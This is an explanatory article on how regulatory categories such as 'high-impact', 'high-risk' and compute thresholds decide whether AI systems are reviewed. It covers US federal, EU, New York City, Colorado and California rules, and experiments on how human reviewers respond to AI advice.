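# How the category given to an AI system determines whether it is reviewed for safety

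## How can a label decide whether an AI system is reviewed?

Governments, armed forces and AI companies review some artificial intelligence systems before people rely on them. A review can be a test, a written risk assessment, an outside inspection or an official's signature. Few rules require a review of every system. A rule normally names a category, such as "high-risk system", "weapon system" or "frontier model" (a general-purpose model near the most capable of its time), and requires somebody to test, document or approve the systems in it. The condition that sets off these duties is the review trigger. Nobody has to check a system that doesn't meet the trigger under that rule, even if it runs on the same code and makes the same mistakes as one that does.

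In April 2025 the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) told federal agencies which of their AI uses need safeguards. A use is "high-impact" when the AI's output serves as "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a significant effect on rights or safety. The agency must test such a use beforehand, assess its impact, and stop it if it cannot meet the minimum practices. Agencies reported 3,611 AI uses for 2025, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). About 12% were labeled high-impact, according to *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* from FedScoop, a news site on government technology. The minimum practices do not apply to the other roughly 3,200 uses, some of which are still in planning and some already retired.

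### Why rules sort systems at all

Review takes money and expert time, and AI is now in ordinary office software. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) calls it "impracticable" to require a separate report on every use of off-the-shelf commercial AI. Agencies need only certify that they have such uses, but they must report any high-impact use individually.

Most software does little harm when it fails. Schuett (2019) points out in *Defining the scope of AI regulations* that the usual definitions of AI include game-playing programs, which need no regulation. Lawyers call such a definition over-inclusive. A definition is under-inclusive if it leaves out systems that do need regulation, and it can have both faults. For example, if the law defines AI as a system that achieves its goals, it excludes a self-driving car that cannot reliably recognise pedestrians,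 because the car fails at its goal.

A definition should also be fair to the people it binds. The EU's Court of Justice requires that rules let people know exactly what their obligations are, and American courts can strike down a statute so vague that people must guess at its meaning. Schuett adds that a definition should be workable with the information people normally have and should survive technical change. These demands conflict because a definition based on a precise number soon goes out of date, and one broad enough to last leaves companies unsure what it covers.

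So there is a reasonable case for narrow categories, and other fields have long used them. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), an expert study requested by the state's governor, gives two American examples. Businesses with under $500,000 in yearly revenue are exempt from certain record-keeping duties under federal wage law, and banks with $250 billion or more in assets get extra scrutiny from the Federal Reserve. A bank with $249 billion is hardly safer than one with $250 billion, and the study acknowledges that most risks rise gradually, while a threshold divides them at a single point.

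### What a category can rest on

Rules draw their lines on four bases, often more than one at a time.

A system's declared purpose can decide whether it is reviewed. Under the EU's AI Act, a system's category depends largely on its "intended purpose", which is the use that the provider (the company that develops or markets the system) states in its instructions, sales materials and technical documents. Software is on the Act's high-risk list if its provider offers it for screening job applicants, but not if the provider offers the same software for sorting holiday photographs.

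A rule can instead depend on the system's part in a decision, as OMB's "principal basis" test does. Under such a rule, a program that scores scholarship essays is covered if officials decide mainly on the score, but it may not be if the score is one of many things they consider.

A technical measure avoids such questions by using a number. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps). Export controls similarly use chip performance. Developers can estimate training compute before training starts, because they have to budget for it. As *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* observes, test results exist only after a model is developed, and its effect on the public can be measured only after release. A duty about how to collect training data therefore cannot sensibly depend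 on test results or public effects. However, outsiders struggle to verify how much compute a developer used.

The last basis is the system's status, meaning who holds it and what stage it has reached. OMB exempts small, short pilot projects from its minimum practices and does not apply them to the intelligence agencies at all. Likewise, a rule that applies only after sale or public release does not cover a model that a company uses only in-house. Rules can also cover internal work. According to the California study, biosecurity rules govern internal research whether or not anything leaves the laboratory.

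### Who assigns the category

The developer or user of an AI system often classifies it, which is known as self-classification. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), providers in the EU decide whether their system's purpose is high-risk, and national market surveillance authorities supervise that judgement. A customer that uses a low-risk system for a high-risk purpose takes on the provider's duties, including classifying the system. In the American scheme, the agency using the AI classifies it. An official who disagrees with OMB's presumption that a use is high-impact must notify the agency's chief AI officer in writing, and that officer may overrule the decision. Regulators sometimes keep some of the power to classify. For instance, the EU's AI Act lets the regulator consider evidence besides training compute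 when deciding which models pose systemic risk.

Self-classification exists because the developer usually knows the system best, and because a regulator that classified every system itself would have to examine them all, which sorting was meant to avoid. But the developer also has the most to gain from a category with light requirements. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* cites an earlier AI rule in New York to warn that "widespread null compliance" is likely where the regulated party alone decides whether a rule covers it. Hardly anyone files anything, and an outsider cannot tell whether a firm that hasn't filed is exempt or ignoring the rule.

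In the federal inventory, agencies that classify their own AI uses reach very different results. The Department of Health and Human Services put two of its nearly 450 AI uses in the high-impact category, as FedScoop reported in *Fewer than 1% of HHS's AI uses are 'high impact.'* The share was 23% at Homeland Security, 36% at Justice and 59% at Veterans Affairs. Differences in the agencies' work explain some of that spread, but it is harder to see how they explain the figure for a health department, since OMB presumes that uses with a significant effect on human health are high-impact. Still, the published entries have too little detail to prove that the department misclassified anything. Across the government, agencies overrode the high-impact presumption for 110 uses, and many said the AI was not a "principal basis" for a decision.

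### Ways out of review

A capability can go unreviewed because the definition of AI doesn't cover it. The AI Act covers only systems that infer from their input how to produce an output, and the European Commission stresses that not all automated decision-making qualifies. A scoring formula that officials wrote by hand may fall outside the Act even if it refuses a person the same benefit that a machine-learning model would.

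A policy can also explicitly exempt certain categories of system from review. The U.S. Department of Defense's directive on autonomous weapons, *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), states that it does not apply to cyber capabilities or unarmed platforms.

Developers can avoid a numerical trigger by staying under the threshold. The EU's automatic presumption doesn't apply to a model trained with 9 × 10²⁴ operations, however capable it is, though the regulator can still step in on other grounds.

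An organization can also avoid review by classifying its own system as lower-risk, and the law may allow this. *Article 6* of the AI Act, in the European Commission's online text, lets a provider declare a system on the high-risk list not high-risk because its task is minor or preparatory, provided it documents the assessment and registers the system. American agencies need only change a label. Around the compliance deadline of April 2026, the Department of Energy moved two uses at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, including Microsoft's Copilot office assistant, from high-impact to not high-impact, according to FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. The lower label may well be right for an office assistant, but the change removed every duty that came with the high-impact label.

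Finally, a developer can split a system into components that each look harmless in their own paperwork. For example, one product might detect faces, a second match them against a list, and a third rank the matches. The Commission's draft guidelines would counter this by assessing the combined system. The law firm Freshfields reads them as excluding only parts that are truly separable, do procedural or preparatory work, and contribute nothing to the high-risk purpose.

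### Scope, gap and evasion

A system may escape review because of a limit of scope, a gap, or evasion. A limit of scope means the rule-makers knew about such systems and left them out on purpose, as OMB did with pilots, so anyone who objects to it disagrees with the policy itself. A gap is a case the rule-makers did not foresee. Evasion means somebody arranges the label to avoid the duties, while the system still does what the rule was written to cover.

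EU law has a recent example of a gap, though it concerns a ban and not a review. The AI Act of 2024 did not expressly prohibit systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) amended the Act to add the prohibition, citing technological and social developments since 2024. The ban covers systems intended to make such images, as well as systems that foreseeably produce them and lack reasonable safeguards, so a provider cannot avoid it by declaring another purpose.

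The Commission's draft guidelines cover the case of a provider that tries to avoid the high-risk category by excluding high-risk uses in its terms of service while promoting them in its advertisements and examples. Under the draft, the exclusion alone is "insufficient", and the system's purpose would be determined from all the materials together. The guidelines would not bind courts even in final form.

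From outside, it can be hard to tell whether an AI system moved to a lower category because its function changed or only because its description did. The federal refugee office receives hundreds of forms a day about the safety of children who have left its care. Its 2024 inventory entry described an AI tool that would recommend which forms staff should handle first, and put it in the safety category used at the time. The 2025 inventory has a very similar entry under a new title. It mentions extracting data and checking that forms are complete, but not setting priorities, and it lists the use as not high-impact. If the office dropped the ranking function, the lower category is correct and the rule worked, but if only the description changed, this is evasion. The entry doesn't show which happened. Quinn Anex-Ries, an analyst at the advocacy group Center for Democracy and Technology, told FedScoop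 that the department's two-sentence justifications left open whether its reading of OMB's definition was "faithful" or "opportunistic".

The same caution applies to agencies that withdrew tools as the April deadline arrived. Veterans Affairs moved four high-impact uses back to "pre-deployment" or retired them, which exempted them from the requirements. If it actually switched the tools off, it did what OMB asks of any agency that cannot comply.

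### One model under four labels

Suppose a company has a model that recognises people and vehicles in images, and sells it in four forms.

| Sold as | What it does | Kinds of rule that might apply |
|---|---|---|
| A camera sensor | Marks people and vehicles in the picture | Product-safety law, if the camera protects people from a machine; export controls on the hardware; possibly no AI rule |
| A search tool | Finds every stored image of one face or number plate | Privacy law; rules on biometric identification; government-use rules, if officials decide mainly on the match |
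| An assistant that recommends | Ranks which travellers an officer should stop | Rules for high-risk or high-impact systems; any rules for decision-support systems, where a person formally decides |
| A system that acts on its own | Locks a gate, or selects and fires at a target | Product-safety law for the gate; weapons rules, including senior Pentagon approval in some cases, for the weapon |

The model's raw error rate on a given set of images is the same in each row. The consequences of an error differ, which is the sound reason for treating the rows differently. If the model mistakes a shadow for a person, a sensor distracts a guard, while a weapon may fire. However, a buyer can change those consequences by feeding the sensor's output into the assistant or letting officers treat a search result as conclusive. A compute threshold would apply equally to all four rows, since the training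 was the same, and would probably exclude them, because image recognition seldom needs anything like 10²⁵ operations.

*Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (FedScoop, 2026) describes similar changes that the Department of Homeland Security made to real systems in July 2026. The department removed the high-impact label from a database of visa applicants that immigration officers use, with facial recognition, to look for fraud. It said the database works as an advanced search function and is not a principal basis for any decision. Whether that is accurate depends on what officers do when the database returns a match. The department's immigration enforcement agency also moved a number-plate reader back to "pilot", although the department dates its operational use from September 2025. It gave no reason and deleted the entry's information on safeguards.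 But the department raised an airport-security screening tool called Answer Engine to high-impact and published details of how it manages that tool's risks.

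## When does software that advises a person count as making the decision?

Much of the software that affects people's lives is decision-support software, which produces a score, ranking or recommendation and leaves the choice to a person. Whether a rule on automated decisions covers this software depends on how the rule describes the influence its output must have on the decision, and lawmakers have worded this requirement very differently.

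Hiring is a useful test case. Suppose an employer buys software that scores every job applicant from 0 to 100. A recruiter sees the score next to the CV and decides whom to interview. The recruiter gives equal weight to the score, the applicant's experience and a work sample, and may ignore the score. Assume too that the employer is the kind each rule applies to, since one rule applies only to federal agencies. The rules below are ordered roughly from the test that covers the fewest systems to the one that covers the most.

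### California: decisions without human involvement

California's privacy regulator adopted rules on automated decisions in July 2025, and businesses have until January 1, 2027 to comply. The rules cover technology that uses computation to "replace human decisionmaking or substantially replace human decisionmaking", as quoted in the law firm Faegre Drinker's *CPPA Approves Regulations on Automated Decisionmaking Technology*. A business substantially replaces human decision-making when it uses the output to make a decision "without human involvement". A reviewer counts as involved only if they know how to interpret the output, analyze it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision.

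The recruiter in the example does all of this, so the scoring software falls outside the rules. If the recruiter instead approved a ranked list without opening the applications, the rules would apply, and the employer would have to assess the risks, tell applicants about the software beforehand and explain on request how it reached its result. Applicants could also opt out, except in some hiring decisions.

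In March 2024 the California Privacy Protection Agency (2024) proposed a much broader draft, which included technology that "substantially facilitate[s]" human decisions, such as by producing a score that the reviewer uses as "a primary factor". That draft, unlike the final rules, would have covered a recruiter who read every CV but relied mainly on the score. The agency explains in its *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest* that it wanted to concentrate on a "higher-risk use" and make compliance simpler "at this time". It was also responding to commenters who wanted the definition closer to those in other jurisdictions, and it left open the possibility of revisiting the question.

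### The EU: scores that settle the outcome

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's preamble gives online recruiting "without any human intervention" as an example. Read literally, Article 22 is about as narrow as California's test, because it does not apply when a recruiter makes a real choice.

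*OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a judgment of the EU's Court of Justice usually known as SCHUFA, considerably widened the scope of the article. SCHUFA is a German company that sells lenders a score predicting whether a person will repay a loan. A lender turned down a woman, called OQ in the court papers, after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held. It told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret and said that its customers made the actual decisions. Hesse's data protection authority rejected her complaint. She appealed, and the administrative court in Wiesbaden asked the Court of Justice whether the score could itself be an automated decision.

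The judges held that calculating a credit score can itself be a decision under Article 22 of the GDPR, even though the bank formally grants or refuses the loan. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA produced its scores automatically, so the argument was about the word "decision", which the GDPR does not define. The judges read it broadly enough to include the result of a calculation. They then relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that banks refuse a loan "in almost all cases" when the score is too low. If a lender "draws strongly" on a score in this way, the score plays "a determining role", and calculating it counts as a decision.

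The judges' main reason was that the narrower reading would leave a gap. If scoring were only a preparatory step, SCHUFA would owe OQ no explanation of its logic, because it had decided nothing. The bank might owe her an explanation but could not give one, since a lender generally doesn't know how SCHUFA calculates its scores. Under the judgment, scoring of this kind is prohibited unless it is necessary for a contract with the person, a law with suitable safeguards authorizes it, or the person explicitly consents.

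In hiring, then, a software vendor's score could count as the decision if recruiters almost never interview anyone who scores badly. The recruiter in the example gives the score a third of the weight, so the software is probably outside Article 22. The answer is less clear when an employer builds its own scoring software, because the employer then has both the score and the explanation for it, and the gap that worried the judges doesn't arise in the same form.

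The test also depends on evidence about behavior, which can be hard to get. A 2023 commentary on Verfassungsblog, a website for legal scholars, points out that the Court based its treatment of the score as a decision on the Wiesbaden court's description of how lenders act. The Court did not say how often a lender must follow a score before the lender "draws strongly" on it. A high rate of agreement also does not prove reliance. A careful recruiter who reads every application might agree with an accurate score 95% of the time, yet choose the same people without it. Testing for reliance would require hiding the score from some recruiters and comparing their choices with those of recruiters who saw it.

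### New York City: the heaviest factor

New York City's Local Law 144 regulates software that employers use to "substantially assist or replace" discretionary decisions in hiring and promotion. The phrase "substantially assist" is vague, so the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection defined the full phrase in a 2023 rule. A tool meets the definition if the employer relies on its score or ranking alone, gives that output more weight than any other single criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached on other grounds, including a person's judgment.

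The software in the example falls just outside the law. If the employer raises the score's weight from a third to 40% and cuts experience and the work sample to 30% each, the law applies. The employer must then obtain a bias audit every year, publish information about the results and notify candidates. Now suppose the score counts for 60% and experience for 40%. The vendor could split the score into a "skills" score and a "fit" score worth 30% each. On a literal reading, the law would no longer apply because neither score outweighs experience, even though the software still accounts for 60% of the assessment.

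Few recruiters assign numerical weights. If they read the file and form an impression, their employer has to estimate how much the score influenced them, and the employer avoids the cost of an audit if the estimate is low.

### Federal agencies: "a principal basis"

The federal test for high-impact AI uses the phrase "a principal basis," so a decision can have several. A score given the same weight as each of two other factors could well be one of them. New York's rule would exclude the same score because it doesn't outweigh the other factors.

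Software can count as making a decision even when a person is involved. Under OMB's memo, a finding that a use is high-impact is "possible whether there is or is not human oversight". The memo's "principal basis" test covers a recruiter who reads the whole file but relies mainly on the score. California's final rules do not cover that case, although one commenter praised their "without human involvement" wording as being in line with the federal test.

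The memo also lists pre-employment screening for federal jobs among the uses it presumes to be high-impact. An agency using the example software would therefore have to test it, have someone outside the development team review an impact assessment, train its recruiters and let rejected applicants appeal where appropriate, unless it overrode the presumption. The agency could do so because a footnote allows for AI that is part of a decision process in a listed area without being a principal basis for the result. Whether the example software counts as high-impact could therefore depend on a paragraph about how much recruiters use the score.

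### Colorado: any factor that matters

In 2024, Colorado passed one of the first broad state laws on AI, but it never took effect in its original form. The legislature postponed it from February to June 2026. After a federal lawsuit challenged the law, the state's attorney general confirmed that he would not enforce it while a replacement was pending, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*. Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement on May 14, 2026. The new law takes effect on January 1, 2027 unless a legal challenge by the AI company x.AI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026).

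Colorado's new law, the General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, drops the category of "high-risk" systems and instead covers technology whose output "materially influence[s]" a consequential decision, such as one about a job, a loan or a home. The output must be more than a trivial factor (a "non-de minimis factor") and must affect the outcome. The law lists scoring, ranking and recommending among the ways an output can do this. A score with a third of the weight easily meets this test, so the law covers the example as it stands. Even a weight of 10% might be enough if it sometimes changed who got an interview.

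Human review also has a different role in Colorado than in California, where having a competent reviewer exempts the software from the rules. Colorado's rules still cover the software, and a rejected applicant may ask for human review afterwards, "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must have training, consider the primary evidence and not "default to the system output".

The broad test comes with fairly light duties. Vendors must describe their software's intended uses, training data and known limitations. Employers must give notice beforehand and, within 30 days of a rejection, explain what part the software played. The sections on these duties do not require bias testing. Colorado applicants are therefore more likely than New York applicants to learn about a scoring tool, but the tool is less likely to have been audited. The change may have made the broad test easier for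 businesses to accept.

California uses similarly broad wording for its own agencies. The California Department of Technology's *Frequently Asked Questions* defines an automated decision system as one whose output is used to "assist or replace" human discretion and materially affects people. The example software would meet that definition if a state office used it, but the state's privacy rules would not cover it at a private company.

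### Where the answer flips

The table gives the result for the recruiter who weighs the score equally with two other factors, and one change that would reverse it.

| Rule | How much the output must matter | Result for the example | A change that reverses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| California privacy rules | It decides without real human involvement | Not covered | The recruiter approves the ranked list unread |
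| GDPR Article 22 after SCHUFA | It plays a determining role | Probably not covered | Recruiters reject almost everyone with a low score |
| New York City Local Law 144 | It is the only or heaviest factor, or overrules the others | Not covered | The score's weight rises to 40% and the others fall to 30% |
| Federal memo | It is a principal basis | Open, with a presumption that it is covered | No single change, since the answer depends on the agency's written finding |
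| Colorado SB 26-189 | It is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome | Covered | The software summarizes applications and gives no score or ranking |

A cutoff has a wider effect than any of these changes. Suppose the employer sets the software to hide every applicant who scores below 40. The recruiter still reads the remaining applications carefully and sees no change in the process, but no person considers the hidden applicants. The software alone has made the decision about them, and the example meets all five tests.

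Ranking applicants can have nearly the same effect as rejecting them, but less visibly. If the software lists 400 applicants from the highest score to the lowest, a recruiter with ten interviews to offer may stop reading at number 60. The employer can truthfully say that the recruiter had access to every file and authority to choose any applicant. But California's definition of human involvement requires analysis, and the recruiter did not analyze anything about applicant number 300. The regulator's published reasons don't address this case, so an employer could argue that the rules don't apply, and the applicant could argue that they do.

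Colorado's law is more likely to cover a tool that scores people than one that summarizes information about them. It excludes tools that only condense, sort, translate, draft, forward or display information so that a person can review administrative work. If the vendor replaces the score with a paragraph on each applicant that ends with "strong candidate", the paragraph contains a recommendation and the law probably still applies. If the paragraph only condenses the CV, the vendor can claim the exclusion, even though a summary that omits an applicant's most recent promotion could keep that person from getting an interview.

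Colorado's law excludes software that answers consumers' questions in ordinary language if its terms of use forbid consequential decisions and nobody markets, configures or intends it for them. An employer that sets up a general-purpose chatbot to rank applicants would seem to lose the exclusion, even if the terms of use forbid that use. The chatbot's developer probably has no duties in that case, because the law requires documents only from developers who sold or marketed the software for such decisions.

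### Compliance in New York City

Of these rules, Local Law 144 is the only one that specifically targets hiring software and has been in force long enough to have a compliance record. It took effect in July 2023. According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), an employer may not use a covered tool unless an audit within the past year has checked it for bias, information about the audit is public, and candidates have received notice. Employers judge for themselves which tools are covered, without an official deciding in advance. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) describes this as "unfettered discretion" and cites a count of only nineteen published audits in the law's first six months.

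In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues (2024) checked compliance more systematically by having 155 student investigators search for the required documents from 391 employers. Eighteen employers had posted an audit and thirteen had posted a notice.

These low numbers are compatible with almost any rate of compliance. The share of covered employers that published the required audit could be under 5%, if all 391 used covered tools, or 100%, if only the eighteen that published audits did. An employer with no audit or notice on its website may not use scoring software at all, or may use a score but give more weight to experience, as the city's rule allows. It may also have misread the rule, or know that the law applies and be ignoring it. An applicant finds no documents in any of these cases. Telling them apart requires knowing what software the employer runs and how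 its recruiters use the scores, and the law doesn't require an employer that considers itself exempt to publish either fact. The researchers therefore could not count a missing document as a violation, which explains the study's title.

At least five employers had posted an audit, but the students could not find a notice from them. An employer that pays for an audit has probably concluded that its tool is covered, so a missing notice is more suspicious than it would be from an employer that posted no audit. However, the city lets employers notify candidates by email, and an employer might commission an audit voluntarily.

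The published audits may also make the tools look fairer than they are. Nearly all reported impact ratios above 0.8. An impact ratio is the rate at which a tool selects people from one group divided by the rate for the most-selected group, and US employment lawyers commonly treat a figure below 0.8 as a warning sign. The tools may be that even-handed, but Wright and colleagues suggest that the pattern may also arise because employers that get a bad result can stop using the tool or decide that it was never covered.

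New York State Comptroller Thomas DiNapoli published an audit of New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law in December 2025. The audit covered July 2023 to June 2025 and called enforcement "ineffective", criticizing the handling of complaints and the accuracy of the city's compliance reviews, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city had found one instance of possible non-compliance. The comptroller's team examined 32 companies and found 17 instances that the city had missed, according to RiskTemplate's guide for employers, *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026).

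This is better evidence of actual breaches than the student survey, because two sets of reviewers looked for violations and reached very different totals. It suggests that at least some of the silence is non-compliance. It doesn't give a citywide rate, because the instances were only potential violations, one company may account for several, and 32 companies are a tiny share of New York's employers. According to the comptroller's notice, reposted by the local blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the city had particular trouble identifying non-compliance when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post an audit. The city has agreed to adopt most of the audit's recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

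### Spreadsheets and search filters

The best argument for a narrow test is that a broad one would cover a lot of ordinary office work. A spreadsheet that averages three interviewers' marks processes personal data and produces a score that guides a decision. A recruiter who searches a database for "nurse" and "night shift" excludes everyone whose CV uses other words. If the spreadsheet and the search both needed a yearly audit, small employers would spend money to learn very little, and applicants would get so many notices that they would probably stop reading them.

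Businesses in California repeatedly objected that the state's rules could cover ordinary software. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *FSOR Appendix B*, which collects public comments and the agency's replies, includes complaints that even the final wording could cover decades-old tools for inventory, safety statistics or routine bonuses. One comment asked for an exemption for recruiters' search terms. Governor Gavin Newsom raised a similar objection in October 2025 when he vetoed SB 7, a bill on AI in the workplace. The bill would have made employers give notice even of "the most innocuous tools", such as basic scheduling software, according to the law firm Fisher Phillips' *California Governor Vetoes No Robo Bosses Act*.

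A rule can exclude spreadsheets without excluding every tool that involves a human. Colorado combines a broad test with a list of exceptions, including calculators, spell-checkers, and spreadsheets that need human analysis and contain no machine learning. The federal memo's definition of AI leaves out software that only follows rules written by people. Such exclusions can miss harmful software, because a hand-written formula can do as much harm as a trained model. California therefore exempts a spreadsheet or calculator only if it does not replace human decision-making. It also refused to exempt search software, because an employer could rely on a search to decide who gets hired.

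A law can also set different duties for software that makes a decision and software that assists with one, rather than fully regulating the first and exempting the second. California's SB 947, which the legislature passed in 2026, would forbid employers to rely solely on AI to fire or discipline workers and would require human oversight and verification when AI only assists, according to *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026* from the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney.

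The critics of California's narrow test also doubted that a human reviewer is much of a safeguard, because people tend to accept a machine's output without checking it enough (automation bias). They wanted the rules to guarantee reviewers enough time and resources, and warned that employers would add a token reviewer to avoid the rules, as they believed companies had done under New York's law. The regulator replied that analyzing an output already includes spending the necessary time on it, and that a business "cannot self-certify out of coverage".

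The regulator is right as a matter of law. An employer that wrongly considers itself exempt breaks the rules in both California and New York. The New York record suggests that detecting these violations is the harder problem. Applicants in California get the notice only if the employer has already concluded that its recruiters are not really involved, and an applicant who gets no notice has little reason to complain.

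## Does a human who makes the final call justify lighter review?

Rules that require less review of advisory software assume that the person using it will catch its mistakes. Suppose a program handles 1,000 cases and gets 100 wrong. If a reviewer corrects 80 of those errors but changes 10 right answers to wrong ones, 30 errors remain. A reviewer who corrects only 20 and introduces 90 new errors leaves 170, more than if no one had reviewed the results. Both reviewers would satisfy a rule that requires only that a person have the authority to change the result.

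### How advice shapes a choice

Automation bias can lead someone to follow a machine's bad advice (an error of commission) or to do nothing because the machine raised no alarm (an error of omission). People also make the opposite mistake, which psychologists call algorithm aversion, and reject good advice because it comes from a machine.

People have died both when operators relied on an automated system and when they rejected its output. In 2003, failures in the Patriot air-defense missile's automated tracking and identification contributed to two accidents that killed three people. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) points out that standard practice favored the system's automated settings. In 1988, the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's combat system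 had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected that output.

Better software does not necessarily improve the human check, because a reviewer who has seen 500 correct recommendations in a row has little reason to study the next one. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people make more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate system than with one whose accuracy varies.

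The way software presents its advice can also steer a person before they have considered the case. Ranked lists can do this, as in the hiring example, and so can default settings. If a form opens with "reject" already selected, agreeing takes one click, while disagreeing may take a written reason and a conversation with a manager. Time pressure makes these effects worse. An official with 200 files and a seven-hour day has about two minutes for each. Ben Green, who studies government algorithms at the University of Michigan, has said that people who review Gmail account bans are "on a tight schedule" with many cases to get through, according to the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025). In the best-known military example, Israeli personnel reportedly had only seconds to approve targets suggested by a system called Lavender, though that reporting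 has since been disputed.

### Experiments with aircraft

Horowitz and Kahn tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. In each of ten rounds, participants saw a picture of an aircraft and had seven or ten seconds to decide whether it belonged to their own military or an enemy's. In most rounds they then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the recommendation was correct and whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing.

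Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. Knowing a little about AI seemed to make people more deferential. The predicted rate of switching after AI advice was 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for those in the middle of the range and 16% for those with the most. People also switched more when the task was harder. But when told the adviser had been extensively tested, participants switched more often for a human analyst than for an AI, so some of the switching is ordinary deference to an expert.

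A changed answer isn't necessarily a mistake. The participants got only 53% right in practice, barely better than guessing, so it made sense for them to listen to an adviser they believed to be well tested. The main results are therefore better evidence of how easily advice changes people's answers than of how much harm it does.

Kahn and colleagues came closer to measuring harm. In May 2025 they ran the same experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the AI's answer against a guide to the aircraft's features, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice 3.9% of the time, compared with 9.0% for the other group.

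Those low percentages include rounds in which the AI was right. For rounds in which it was wrong, the researchers' statistical model estimates rates of 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the others. So cadets adopted the AI's wrong answer about one time in twelve, even though they had just given their own answer. Many office programs show the score first, which probably makes independent judgment harder.

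The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of rounds, but this is probably an overestimate. The researchers counted people as following advice only if they switched answers. They say they analyzed only rounds in which the AI disagreed with the person, but they included 516 rounds for the cadets, which is nearly all of the roughly 524 easier rounds with AI advice that 236 cadets would have had. The analysis therefore seems to include rounds in which the AI confirmed a correct answer and the person had no reason to switch.

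The cadets' lower error rate may not come from their training. They were better at the task to begin with (77% correct in practice, against 52%), knew more about AI, and took the test three years later. The statistical model adjusts for practice scores and background in AI, but West Point may also attract people who are harder to sway, and the model cannot separate that from the effect of training.

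Cadets switched nearly twice as often for an adviser described as extensively tested as for one still in testing, while the comparison group barely distinguished between the two. This suggests that some reviewers can adjust their trust sensibly if they know how well a system has been tested. A rule that exempts advisory software from testing may leave them without that information.

### Experiments with job and loan applicants

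*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, studied professionals instead of the general public. It comes from the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service. The researchers first had 528 people in Italy and Germany do sums for five minutes and decide how much of a loan to repay. They used the results to train AI models to predict who would perform well. The "generic" models used gender and nationality and favored men strongly and Germans slightly, while the "fair" models ignored both characteristics.

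Then 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals each looked at 12 pairs of these applicants and chose one person from each pair. Of the professionals, 460 decided alone, 474 had advice from a fair AI and 477 had advice from a generic one. The researchers paid them according to how an applicant they chose had performed, and warned those with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

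The professionals often ignored the advice. Even when the AI gave one applicant a clearly better grade, they chose that person only about 55% of the time, and most would have earned more by always following the AI. Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion. The advice still changed who got the jobs and loans. Professionals who decided alone tended to favor women and Germans. Those with the generic AI discriminated against women and Italians. With the fair AI, the gender gap disappeared but the nationality gap remained. Despite the warning, the professionals were as likely to follow the discriminatory AI as the fair one.

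People who ignored much of the advice still passed on its bias. The 477 professionals with the generic AI made over 5,700 choices between them, and a small influence in the same direction each time is enough to change the overall result. No single reviewer sees that result, so somebody has to compare outcomes across all the decisions. A rule that relies on the person handling each case doesn't require anyone to do so.

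The generic AI strongly favored men, and the professionals often overruled it, so they probably reduced the effect of that preference. But they lost accuracy by doing so, and they earned no more with an AI's help than without it.

In follow-up interviews, 13 of the participants asked for clearer guidance on when to overrule an AI and for feedback on how their decisions turned out. They believed they could add most by judging an applicant's particular circumstances. HIIG, a Berlin research institute, similarly argues for human judgment in ambiguous loan applications. A loan officer who learns that an applicant's income fell because of parental leave, which the score may not reflect, can contribute much more than one who sees only the inputs the software has already used.

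None of these experiments used a current language model. The aircraft adviser gave an answer with no explanation, and the hiring models gave grades. A language model can produce a fluent argument for a wrong answer, and Kahn and colleagues note that AI errors now tend to be plausible instead of obvious. That could make reviewers more likely than the cadets to accept wrong answers. But a written explanation might also help reviewers by giving them a specific claim to check.

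### Green's objection to oversight rules

Green (2021) argues that rules requiring human oversight can themselves do harm by making a flawed system look acceptable. An agency can justify buying a doubtful tool by saying that an official makes the final decision. If the tool harms someone, the vendor can say the tool only gave advice, and the agency can blame the official. Green writes that this lets both "shirk accountability for algorithmic harms".

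Before an agency could use an algorithm, Green would require it to justify involving the algorithm in the decision at all and to show evidence that the proposed form of human oversight works. The public would then review the justification through a democratic process, and the agency could not adopt the algorithm without approval. A human reviewer could still count in a system's favor, but only after somebody had tested the reviewer and the software together.

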